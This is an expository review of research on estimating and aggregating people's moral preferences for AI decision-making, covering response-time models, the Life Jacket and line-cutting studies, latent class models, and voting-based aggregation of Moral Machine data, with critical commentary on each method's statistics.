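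There is a good theoretical reason to expect response times to help. With the boundary at 1, someone with a drift of 2 chooses A 98% of the time, and someone with a drift of 4 does so almost always. Eight answers would usually be the same for both, but the second person decides about twice as fast. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) makes the same point, that response times add most when preferences are strong. Response times could also keep a weight finite when all of a person's choices agree with it, because an unlimited drift would imply instant decisions. In an experiment on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found that response times improved predictive accuracy. A similar improvement is harder to achieve with moral dilemmas that respondents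 see only once each, on a public website.

### Recovering an average from anonymous answers

Response times may be useful even when each person answers only once. Suppose 40% of a population has a drift of 4 towards A, and the other 60% has a drift of 1 towards B. The average drift is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 in favour of A. With a boundary of 1, however, only 47% of people choose A, so a pooled logit model would estimate a slight preference for B. Collecting more choices on this dilemma would not correct that, because choices do not show that the minority feels more strongly.

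In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved that response times make it possible to recover the average drift here. Their estimator counts a choice of A as positive and a choice of B as negative, gives faster choices more weight, and takes the average. They also showed how to estimate the boundary from the response times, so researchers do not need to know it beforehand. On simulated data and on an experiment about earlier and later rewards, the method did about as well as one given the true boundary, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value however much data it used.

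The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are just hastier than others, the method overestimates how strongly they feel. The problem is greatest for very fast answers, whose weight is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = 1, an answer given after 0.05 time units counts as about 19 units of drift, so accidental clicks could dominate the average. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal boundaries and for the time people spend taking in the options. Moral Machine data would need both adjustments, since some visitors study every icon and others rush through thirteen dilemmas on a phone.

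## Purpose-built surveys and rule-based models

Most Moral Machine visitors made about a dozen pairwise comparisons and gave no reasons. Researchers who design their own surveys reach far fewer people but can ask each one to rank three or four options, rate how much each feature matters or explain a choice in writing. They can also limit the dilemmas to a handful of features, so that a computer can test every simple rule.

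Ranking three options yields three pairwise comparisons, and ranking four yields six. These comparisons carry less information than the same number of separate answers, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

### The Life Jacket survey

In late 2020, Mohsin and colleagues recruited 700 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the answers of 673. In their dilemma, a plane is about to crash and only one life jacket is left. Each participant ranked the passengers in 17 scenarios. Twelve scenarios had two passengers, four had three and one had four, so each person's rankings gave 30 pairwise comparisons.

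Seven features describe each passenger: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would raise that chance. Only the last feature matters for maximising the expected number of survivors. The program drew the values at random but excluded unlikely combinations, such as a child with dependents. This random design gives more information about how people trade features off than most Moral Machine dilemmas, which vary one attribute at a time. Afterwards, participants rated the importance of each feature from 0 to 10 and explained their choices in a short text.

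Mohsin and colleagues fitted five models to each participant separately. One was a lexicographic model, which compares passengers on the top-ranked feature and moves to the next only if they tie. It groups survival chances and ages into bands, such as "child" and "middle-aged" for age. With exact values, almost every pair of passengers would differ on the top feature, so the lower-ranked features would hardly matter.

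Finding the best lexicographic rule for inconsistent answers is NP-complete, so besides trying every rule, the team wrote a faster randomised search:

1. For each unused feature and each direction (such as younger first or older first), take the comparisons in which the passengers differ on that feature. Calculate the share that the direction predicts correctly.
2. Draw a feature and direction at random, with probability proportional to that share, and place it next in the order.
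3. Discard the comparisons that it predicts correctly.
4. Repeat until no features or no comparisons are left.
5. Run the whole procedure several times and keep the rule that fits the training answers best.

Suppose the passengers differ in age in 20 comparisons, and the participant favoured the younger one in 15 of them. "Younger first" has a share of 0.75 and "older first" a share of 0.25. The two shares add up to 1 for every feature, so each of the seven features has a one-in-seven chance of coming first, whatever the participant answered. At every later step, the remaining features are also equally likely to be drawn. As published, the procedure therefore draws the order of the features at random, and the answers influence only the directions. It selects between orders only in step 5. Enough runs seem to make up for this, since the search fits the answers almost as well as trying every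 rule.

Step 3 is also odd. In a lexicographic rule, the top feature determines the prediction for every comparison in which the passengers differ on it, even when that prediction is wrong. The procedure keeps the wrongly predicted comparisons, and they influence the directions of lower features, although lower features cannot correct those predictions.

The team trained each model on four-fifths of a person's comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. One of the alternative models was a decision tree, which predicts a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions.

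| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The more flexible models fit the training answers better but don't predict new ones any better. With about 24 training comparisons per person, all five models overfit badly. The held-out scores may also be slightly too high, because if comparisons from the same ranking were split between the training and test sets, a model could sometimes infer a test answer from two training answers.

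The table also lacks a pooled baseline. A logit model with one set of weights, fitted to all 20,190 comparisons, would have very little noise in those weights. If it predicted more than 65% of held-out choices, fitting each person separately would have lowered accuracy overall.

### Do people follow lexicographic rules?

Mohsin and colleagues suggest that people may make moral judgements with simple rules instead of calculating a utility for each outcome. They report that the best rule for each person matches 79.8% of that person's choices, far more than random guessing would, and that lexicographic rules predict choices about as well as more complex models.

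Random guessing is too low a baseline for a rule chosen after seeing the answers. Suppose a participant tossed a coin for all 30 comparisons, and a researcher fitted a rule that checks features in an order fixed in advance. If each feature has three equally common levels, the first will decide about 20 comparisons, the second about 7, and the next two the remaining 3. A researcher who picks the better direction for each feature will match 63% of the coin tosses on average. Also choosing the best of the 5,040 possible orders raises the figure further. An unknown but probably large part of the 79.8% is therefore overfitting, and the held-out score of 62% is a better guide to how well the rules predict new answers.

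The similar held-out scores don't show which model is right either. A logit model with suitable weights can reproduce a lexicographic rule, and a lexicographic rule with age at the top will usually agree with a weighted sum in which age has by far the largest weight. Two models that agree on most comparisons will have similar accuracy whichever is right, and this much noise makes the difference even harder to see. The lexicographic model did score two or three points lower than the others. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap over 20,000 comparisons, but the odd search procedure might.

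A better test would use comparisons for which the theories predict different choices. For example, someone who puts the young first could be asked to choose between a sick child whom the jacket would barely help and a healthy adult with five dependents whom it would probably save. A strict lexicographic rule predicts that they will choose the child however much the other features favour the adult, while a weighted sum predicts that they will switch to the adult once the adult's advantages are large enough.

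The order of features in a participant's importance ratings had an average correlation of 0.37 with the order in their best-fitting rule, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The two orders therefore agreed on about 14 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven features, compared with 10 or 11 by chance. Participants rated gender and income as relatively unimportant, yet many of the fitted rules placed them above the chances of survival.

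Mohsin and colleagues conclude that people's reports are not fully consistent with their choices. Some of the mismatch must come from the fitted orders, though, because 30 noisy answers cannot precisely determine an order of seven features. The team also turned the ratings into lexicographic rules, trying all possible directions, and these matched 65.2% of choices, barely more than the 63% in the coin-tossing example. People may not know their own priorities, or may know them but not apply them lexicographically. Someone who weighs features against each other can truthfully call age the most important and still give the jacket to an older person with much better odds.

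Lexicographic rules are only one kind of shortcut. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a wider family of models, in which a person first simplifies each feature and then combines the results. For example, someone might care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. The model learns these simplifications from the person's choices, then combines the simplified features with a fixed rule, which can be the logit formula or a count of how many features favour each option.

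In a kidney allocation task, these models predicted choices at least as well as earlier ones. As with the Life Jacket data, this accuracy doesn't prove that people think this way. But a researcher can test a learned simplification with one more question. If the one in the example is right, the person should be indifferent between two patients who differ only in having one or five dependents.

### Rules with exceptions

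Many moral rules have exceptions that nobody has written down. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied the rule against cutting in line. They wrote 25 short stories set at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security, in which someone has a reason to skip the queue. One deli customer wants to ask the cashier for a new spoon. Each participant read the stories for one location and judged whether cutting was acceptable. The analysis covers 301 people who passed an attention check.

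Participants also rated how cutting would affect the first, middle and last person in line, the person cutting, and the group as a whole. They estimated how likely such a situation was and how things would turn out if people were always allowed to cut for this reason. The last question tests for universalisation, the idea that an act is acceptable if everyone could feel free to do it.

The team represented the judgements with a scenario-evaluation-preference network, or SEP-net. It extends the CP-net, a diagram of preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "at the airport, refuse; elsewhere, agree unless I am late". A SEP-net has three layers:

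- Scenario variables describe the situation, here the location and the reason for cutting.
- Evaluation variables hold a person's estimates of the consequences, which can depend on the scenario.
- The preference variable is the final judgement, which can depend on both.

A direct link from location to judgement represents a rule that people apply without further thought. The path through the evaluations represents the exceptions, where people consider what would happen if someone broke the rule. Judgements at the airport differed from those at the other two locations, so the team included the direct link.

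SEP-Table is the more accurate of their two networks. For each story and rating question, it sorts the training participants into four groups by their rating and records whether most people in each group approved. The team left out the ratings of how the person cutting would fare, because these had no clear effect on the judgement. To predict a new participant's judgement about the spoon, the network uses each of her ratings to place her in a group and counts that group's majority judgement as one vote, for six votes in total. It predicts the judgement with the most votes or, in a tie, the more common judgement for that location.

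The second network, SEP-SVM, replaces the lookup tables with small support vector machines (SVMs). Both networks were compared with four standard classifiers: XGBoost and random forests, which each combine many decision trees; an SVM, which fits a boundary between approvals and refusals; and VORACE, which takes a vote among neural networks.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Standard deviation across test sets |
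|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 2.6 points |
| XGBoost | 78.7% | 2.3 points |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 2.5 points |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.7 points |
| VORACE | 71.7% | 0.9 points |
| Single SVM | 71.2% | 1.9 points |

According to the abstract, the model outperforms standard machine learning methods, but SEP-Table only ties with XGBoost run on its default settings. A single SVM did much worse than the network built from small SVMs, so treating each story separately seems to help. The published precision and recall imply that participants judged cutting acceptable in about 42% of cases, so always predicting "not acceptable" would be right about 58% of the time. A stronger baseline would predict the majority judgement for each story. Without it, it is unclear how much the ratings improve the predictions.

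The 78.7% is also not comparable with scores on the Moral Machine data, because every model in the table receives the participant's own ratings of the consequences. An AI system would have to ask for these ratings or guess them. SEP-Table also needs a separate set of lookup tables for each story, so it cannot predict judgements about a new reason for cutting. People handle new reasons easily, and the project was meant to explain that ability.

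Awad, Levine and colleagues also take the gradual variation in approval from story to story as a sign that people weigh consequences and do not simply follow a rule. But approval by 60% of a group could also mean that 60% of its members follow a strict rule that allows cutting the line in that case, while the others follow one that forbids it. Ratings of universalisation correlated most strongly with the judgements, but people may rate the consequences to fit a judgement they have already made. The team varied whether participants gave the ratings before or after judging and found no effect on the judgements, which is compatible with either explanation.

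### Types of respondent

If people follow different principles, a latent class model may be able to sort them into types. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) used one to represent moral uncertainty in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. Philosophers have proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right should weight each theory by its credibility. The paper uses classes of people in place of theories and weights each class by its share of the population.

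The data came from a 2017 survey of 99 Dutch car commuters, who supported or opposed each of 16 transport policies. Each policy would raise or lower vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year, and traffic deaths by 5 a year. The 16 policies covered every combination of increases and decreases.

Martinho and colleagues fitted models with one to four classes and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a high log-likelihood and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the models scored 1,479, 1,400, 1,370 and 1,361 respectively. The BIC was still improving at four classes, but the team chose three because they judged that four or more would be too many to interpret.

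To support this choice, they also measured how much each added class improved the log-likelihood, with 4% as the threshold for a substantial gain. The fourth class improved it by 26.4, which is 3.7% of the one-class model's value, the baseline they used, but 4.2% of the three-class model's. Whether this criterion supports a fourth moral type therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

The table gives the weights in the three-class model. An increase in an attribute counts as +1 and a decrease as −1. The names are those used in the paper.

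| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Vehicle tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 |
| Deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 |
| Value of opposing any policy | −0.52 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

For the "Efficient" class, a policy that lowers taxes and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths has a value of 1.02 + 1.72 − 0.75 − 0.36 = 1.63. Opposing it has a value of 1.24, so the logit formula predicts 60% support. Predicted support is 92% among the "Financially-driven" and only 3% among the "Want-it-all's", a disagreement that a single set of weights cannot represent.

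The classes are less certain than their names suggest. The smallest corresponds to about 14 people, whom Martinho and colleagues describe as caring only about taxes because no other weight is statistically significant. But the 95% interval for their weight on deaths runs from about −1.15 to 0.02, so they may care about deaths quite a lot. The main text doesn't report held-out accuracy or mention repeating the fit from different starting points, the usual precaution against stopping at a local optimum.

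A simulation could show whether 99 people are enough to recover three classes. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) ran this kind of check on a model of decisions about humanitarian aid, using a synthetic population whose moral types were known in advance. The model recovered these types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement between two groupings and 1 is perfect agreement. But it was trained on 98 million simulated choices and has not yet been trained on real ones. For the much smaller real study, Nowak plans to compare it with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A simulation with only as many respondents as Martinho and colleagues had would be a much harder test.

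Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems choosing policies for society. One used the single-class model, and the other averaged the values of the three classes, weighted by their shares. The systems made different choices in only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies, or 1.7%.

The two systems rarely made different decisions because their weights are nearly proportional. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the "morally uncertain" system also ends up with a single set of weights. According to the published values, these are between 1.15 and 1.35 times those of the one-class model, and multiplying every weight by the same number would change no decision. The latent classes describe the disagreement between people, but averaging them removes it. A system that let each class vote, or that declined to choose when the classes were far apart, would make more use of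 them.

### Preferences that depend on past allocations

All the models so far assume that a feature has the same weight whatever has happened before. This assumption is doubtful when a resource is given out over time. Someone might want the first doses of a cure to go to caregivers, but prefer to treat the elderly next once most caregivers have been treated.

Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (2023), modelled such changes in a hypothetical epidemic. They considered six overlapping groups: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who follow public health advice, military personnel and essential workers. If xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, the value of a situation is:

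R = w₁ min(x₁, c₁) + … + w₆ min(x₆, c₆)

Each group has a weight wᵢ and a threshold cᵢ, beyond which further cures for that group add nothing to the total. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.4, while the elderly have a weight of 2 and a threshold of 0.9. At first, curing another tenth of the caregivers adds 0.3, and curing another tenth of the elderly adds 0.2. Once 40% of caregivers are cured, curing more of them adds nothing, so the elderly take priority. With a plain weighted sum, caregivers would take priority throughout.

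Participants compared pairs of policies, each of which assigned the cure to one group after another over three phases. They saw how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk. The model adds up each policy's gains in value over the phases and uses the logit formula to convert the difference between the policies into a probability.

The thresholds make the model harder to fit because they multiply the weights. If a group's cured share jumps from zero to above its threshold within a single phase, the gain is the product wᵢcᵢ, so a weight of 3 with a threshold of 0.4 is indistinguishable from a weight of 4 with a threshold of 0.3. If the share is above the threshold from the start, the gain is always zero and the weight cannot be estimated from the answers. If the share never reaches the threshold, the answers are not enough to determine where the threshold is.

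Chen and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior distribution over weights and thresholds, updated it after every answer and took the average at the end.

They also used active learning, in which earlier answers determine the next question. The program looks for the question whose answer should reveal the most about the parameters. Suppose policy A has a 95% chance of being chosen under half of the plausible parameter settings and a 5% chance under the other half. The answer will then largely show which half is right and gives about 0.71 bits of information. If every setting predicts 50%, the answer gives no information. This calculation would have kept participants waiting, so the team worked out a tree of question sequences beforehand.

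In simulations, 20 questions recovered the parameters reasonably well, and the gains levelled off at around 40. Using the prepared tree reduced accuracy only slightly. But the simulated respondents all followed the model's formula, so this shows only that the procedure works if the formula is right.

The team then put 20 questions to each of 33 people on Mechanical Turk and asked for a brief reason for each answer. Because the participants' true preferences were unknown, the researchers compared these reasons with the fitted priorities and judged that they generally matched. On average, caregivers had the highest priority while few people were cured, and the elderly and those who followed health advice moved ahead later. The team does not claim statistical significance for a sample of this size, and the model has 12 parameters per person to fit from 20 answers.

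The formula produces some of the reported patterns by construction. Chen and colleagues note that the average value of curing each group levels off as more of its members are cured, which fits the intuition of diminishing returns. With positive weights, however, the formula always produces this shape. It also allows priorities to change only when a group reaches its threshold. Testing whether the model predicts held-out answers better than a plain weighted sum would be fairer. The fitted formula also leaves out deaths, although participants saw the number of deaths under each policy. Someone who always chose the policy with fewer deaths would appear to favour whichever groups that policy cured.

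Active learning can make this kind of mistake worse, because it selects questions that are informative if the model is right and may leave out those that would show the model is wrong. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that moral preferences may violate the assumptions that active learning relies on. Researchers could guard against this by including some randomly chosen questions and using the answers only to test the model.

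### What choice models leave out

*Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviews 277 studies to assess how well discrete choice models, such as logit and latent class models, suit moral decisions. It identifies several gaps. People often follow norms about what is right, whatever the consequences. They also use shortcuts or react emotionally, and may come up with reasons only afterwards. Their convictions and motives affect what they choose, but a list of choices doesn't record them. Their answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from what they would do in a real situation.

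The mathematics of random utility models doesn't require self-interest, although economists have often interpreted the models that way and the review argues that they assume it. "Utility" in these models is whatever number best predicts the choice, so a logit model could describe the choices of Life Jacket participants even though they gained nothing from them.

Norms can also enter the model as features. Smeele and colleagues discuss a model of taboo trade-offs, which allows for people finding certain exchanges morally wrong in themselves. In the Dutch transport survey, a researcher could add a feature that equals 1 when a policy lowers taxes but increases deaths. Its weight would measure how much people object to the exchange itself, beyond their dislike of the deaths. The objective would stay convex, but someone has to think of the taboo first. Only one of the health-related choice studies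 in the review used a decision rule other than the standard weighted sum.

Smeele and colleagues propose using machine learning to find such terms automatically, much as scientific regret minimisation does with the Moral Machine data. But flexible models need a lot of data, and the health-related choice studies in the review had between 600 and 10,500 observations. In the Life Jacket study, for example, the neural network had too few answers to learn well.

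Their other suggestion, using language-processing models to analyse what people write about their choices, suits small surveys better. Both the Life Jacket survey and the epidemic study collected written reasons. These could show that a participant had overlooked a feature, refused a trade-off on principle or applied a threshold. However, if people make up their reasons afterwards, as some psychologists believe, the text may describe how they justify a choice better than how they made it. A researcher can test this by checking whether the reasons someone gave for earlier answers help to predict their next answer.

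## Combining individual models into one collective model

Fitted weights predict what one person or country would choose. A machine that acts on behalf of everyone needs a single decision, so its designers also have to choose how to combine the individual models when they disagree. Different ways of combining them can give opposite answers, even if every individual model is perfect.

### From answers to a decision

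The best-known system of this kind is the one that Noothigattu and colleagues built for self-driving cars. They meant it only for emergencies in which every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law does not dictate what to do. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairwise comparisons. Each of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors supplied about 14.
2. Fit a separate probit model, with 23 weights, to each visitor.
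3. Average the weights over all visitors to get one summary model.
4. In an emergency, calculate the value of each option from the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The third step combines the individual models into one because a car has only a fraction of a second to act and cannot run 1.3 million models. Since value is linear in the weights, the car chooses the option with the highest average utility across all visitors.

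Noothigattu and colleagues fit 23 weights to each person's 14 answers. With so few answers, the likelihood usually has no finite maximum, yet they describe plain maximum likelihood and report no penalty, prior or other remedy. They concede that 14 answers may be too few and point to the later hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues. They also expect averaging to cancel much of the noise. Averaging over a million people does cancel errors that are as often too high as too low, but there is no reason to expect the errors in unbounded weights to balance.

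### What the theorem guarantees

With three or more options, different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. For example, plurality counts only first-place votes, while the Borda count gives each option points based on its position in each ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the designer doesn't have to choose between such rules.

The theorem applies when every option has a mean utility and a voter's ranking comes from adding independent noise to each mean and sorting the totals. The noise must have the same distribution for every option, either normal or Gumbel. The probability of each ranking is treated as the share of voters who hold it. Under these assumptions, the option with the highest mean utility wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must count all voters equally (anonymity)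 and treat all options alike (neutrality). It must also be monotonic, meaning that moving a winner up in some rankings never makes it lose or turns a loser into a winner. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

The proof compares pairs of rankings that differ only in that two options are swapped. For example, if options A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, with standard Gumbel noise, a third of voters rank them A, B, C, but only a quarter rank them B, A, C. Every other ranking that places A above B is also more common than the same ranking with A and B swapped. B therefore has no advantage over A that such a rule could reward.

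They also proved a form of consistency for the Borda count and Copeland's rule (which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests). If some options are removed but at least one winner remains, the new winners are the original winners that are still available. Without this property, a car that faced many different sets of options might make glaringly inconsistent choices.

All of this assumes that a single random utility model generates the rankings. The summary model satisfies this assumption by construction, but the voters are a mixture of 1.3 million models, and the theorem can fail for a mixture.

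### When the average and the majority disagree

If three voters have weights of +4, −1 and −1 on a feature, the average weight is +0.67. When two options differ only by one unit of that feature, the system chooses the option with more of it, although two of the three voters prefer the other one.

In the probit model, the three voters choose the first option with probabilities of 1.00, 0.16 and 0.16, so it would get 44% of their votes on average. In the summary model, its support is 75%. Any rule that the theorem covers would pick the first option based on the summary model's figures, but the second based on the voters' own. The theorem is correct, but it describes the summary model's hypothetical electorate rather than these three voters.

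Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the summary to reproduce the voters' average rankings. They found no straightforward way to calculate the best weights for this, so they matched utilities instead, and proved that averaging the weights gives the closest match to the voters' average utility. In the example, however, averaging utilities turns one strong preference and two weak ones into a mild preference that none of the three voters holds. A single probit model fitted to their pooled answers would instead need a weight of −0.15 to reproduce the 44%, and would give the higher utility to the option that most of the voters prefer.

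The weights are relative to each voter's noise, so they do not establish that the first voter cares four times as much, which a utilitarian might claim in defence of the average. Someone who applies a mild preference very consistently also gets a large weight, and so does someone whose 14 answers are consistent by chance.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters more accurately, as a mixture of a few models. In this example, two models would reproduce the 44% exactly, one with a weight of +4 and a one-third share and the other with a weight of −1 and a two-thirds share. But finding a good mixture for 1.3 million voters is generally a non-convex problem, like fitting latent classes, whereas the present system needs only convex fits and an average. The theorem would also no longer apply, so the designer would again have to choose a voting rule and find a fast way to compute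 its winner.

### How the system was tested

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the fitting step on simulated voters with known weights. For each test dilemma, they found the Borda winner twice, once from the true weights and once from weights fitted to simulated comparisons, and counted how often the two winners matched. The main simulation had 20 voters, ten features and five options per dilemma, so a random guess would match 20% of the time. Each of the other rows changes one setting.

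| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Three options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The version with 20 features is the closest to the Moral Machine, where people gave only about half as many answers as the smaller number tested. Doubling the number of voters improved agreement, as expected if individual errors cancel out. A million voters might therefore make up for having few answers from each, but no reported test of this step used more than 40 voters.

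A second simulation tested the averaging step alone, using the voters' true weights. As the number of voters grew, the summary's agreement with the Borda winner rose to 93.9%, so averaging still changed the decision in the remaining 6% or so of dilemmas. The test also favoured averaging, because the simulated weights came from a normal distribution. Weights drawn this way are symmetric, so a large enough population can't be lopsided like the three voters above, and with only two options its average and majority always agree.

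On the Moral Machine models, the summary agreed with the Borda winner in 98.2% of 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten options. To find the Borda winner, the team drew voters at random and sampled a ranking from each voter's fitted model. These figures therefore compare the summary with the fitted models, not with people's actual choices. If the individual models were badly wrong, the summary could match them and still misrepresent the public.

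Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not repeat the first test on real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have decided collectively. This seems too pessimistic for dilemmas with two options. Hundreds of visitors answered each of the common age dilemmas, so the team could have checked whether the summary's choice matches the observed majority's. They could also have predicted held-out answers, but they report neither test. They do cite a related project on distributing food donations, in which many voters answered up to 100 questions and the individual models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

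### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does to a minority. They assumed two groups, each with identical members, and gave every person's list of weights the same length, so that nobody has more pull than anyone else. Each list is then a direction in space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°. The minority's share of those disputes is:

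(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins less as its disagreement with the majority grows. Whether this is unfair depends on the standard. Averaging falls short of proportionality in this model, but a majority vote on each dilemma would give the minority nothing. Feffer and colleagues note that the same happens if a designer takes the median of each weight instead of the mean. The result also depends on every voter's weights having the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues do not fix this length, which is why one voter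 could override two in the earlier example.

Feffer and colleagues then let people report their weights strategically. If the 70% majority's true direction is 0° and the minority's is 120°, the majority can report −25.4°. The minority then does best to report 90°, because a report at right angles to the resulting average pulls that average furthest. The average lies at 0°, which is what the majority wants. Neither group can do better by changing its report, so the two reports form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. If the true directions are too far apart (154.6° or more, for a minority of 30%), no such equilibrium exists, and at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

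This warning applies more to future systems than to the existing data, because visitors to the Moral Machine chose between pictures and could not report weights, and no car acted on their answers.

Random dictatorship avoids both problems by drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. But as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance, which is a serious objection when lives are at stake.

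### Letting country models vote

Another way to achieve proportionality is to share out a long series of decisions among groups of voters. Suppose the same 70 voters want one option and the same 30 want another in each of ten decisions. Choosing the more popular option each time gives the larger group all ten. Proportional Approval Voting instead counts the first decision that satisfies a voter as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and maximises the total across all voters. The larger group then gets seven decisions and the smaller group three.

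Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tried several rules of this kind on the Moral Machine data. They considered about 14 answers too few to model an individual, so they fitted one logit-type model to each of 197 countries with more than 100 answers. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model voted for the option it ranked highest among 100 artificial ones. For comparison, they fitted a single model to 100 answers from each country.

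In 84% of rounds, a model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country chose the most popular option. It did not blend the countries' views proportionally. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly between countries and left the less satisfied countries better off.

These results depend heavily on the fitted weights. The same weights determine both a country's votes and its measured satisfaction, so an error in them affects both and goes unnoticed. A country with 101 answers has very uncertain weights but counts as much as any other. Chandak and colleagues also chose options that divide the countries, because countries usually had very similar preferences over randomly drawn options, so the choice of rule might hardly matter on ordinary dilemmas.

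Another drawback of proportional rules is that a car could act differently in two identical accidents because the smaller group was due a decision in one of them. Proportional Approval Voting also requires knowing all the dilemmas in advance. Sequential Phragmén, which was also tested, handles them one at a time, so it would suit a car better.

### Which policies would countries accept?

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* is about collective consent, meaning which options a society should permit before choosing among them. The voters in its 60 simulated elections are the 137 countries with Bradley–Terry weights. Each election has 100 candidate policies, which are random lists of 24 numbers. A country's value for a policy is found by multiplying each number by the country's corresponding weight and adding the results. In half of the elections, each country approves a fixed share of the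 policies: its top 20%, 30% or 40%. In the other half, each country approves the policies that agree with it on more than half of the artificial dilemmas about which its weights imply a strong opinion.

The paper's basic veto rule protects minorities by letting a group block a policy that all its members disapprove of and rank low enough. A group with 20% of the voters can block such a policy if every member prefers more than 80% of the policies to it. The approval-weighted version makes blocking easier when a policy has few supporters. If half of the voters approve of the policy, the same group's threshold falls to 60%. A stricter combined rule also compares policies in pairs, and permits only unanimously approved policies if any exist.

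| Rule | Elections in which it permitted a policy with under half of countries' approval | Median approval of the least popular permitted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 of 60 | 52% |
| Basic veto | 60 of 60 | 28% |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 of 60 | 61% |
| Combined rule | 0 of 60 | 100% |

The zeros follow from the rules' definitions and would hold for any weights. The other figures depend entirely on the fitted weights and on how the simulation turns them into approvals, because nobody saw these policies.

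Every election contained at least one policy that all 137 countries approved, even when each country approved only 20 of the 100 policies. This would be practically impossible if the countries' preferences were unrelated. Their fitted weights must therefore point in much the same direction, at least on the features that matter most, so these elections are a weak test of minority protection. In them, a simple majority rule never permitted a policy that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto, whereas it did so in 37 of 60 elections that used survey data on kidney allocation.

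### Individual weights from heavy users

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* returns to individuals and uses Moral Machine visitors who answered many dilemmas. It measures how much a system benefits a person compared with deciding every case by a coin toss. Let d be the list of differences between the features of two options, and p the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is:

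ψ = average of d × (p − ½) over all dilemmas

A person's benefit is then w·ψ, where w is that person's list of weights. Because the formula is linear and the achievable impacts form a convex set, a designer can maximise the total benefit by linear optimisation, even with added limits, such as a rule that nobody may end up worse off than under the coin toss. With the three voters from earlier, that rule would leave only the coin toss, because favouring either option harms someone.

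Without such limits, the best system under this measure follows the averaged weights, as the voting-based system does. The paper also proves that if a logit model fitted to pooled answers chooses at random with its predicted probabilities, it has the same impact as asking a randomly drawn respondent each time. The latter method, random dictatorship, remains strategy-proof, but in the worst case it can lose almost all of the achievable benefit.

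Among four datasets, random dictatorship had its highest loss on the Moral Machine data, at 41.8%. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation and 31.0% for food donations. In those two datasets, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, but differed on how much. Moral Machine respondents often disagreed on the direction itself, with fitted weights of opposite signs.

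The reliability of the 41.8% figure depends on the weights, which were poor. In a sample of 200 respondents, individually fitted models predicted 60.1% of held-out answers, despite a ridge penalty, compared with about 76% for pooled models on a somewhat different set of dilemmas. The individual models were right more often than chance, but they were so overconfident that their average log loss (the negative log-likelihood per held-out answer) was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by giving both options 50% every time.

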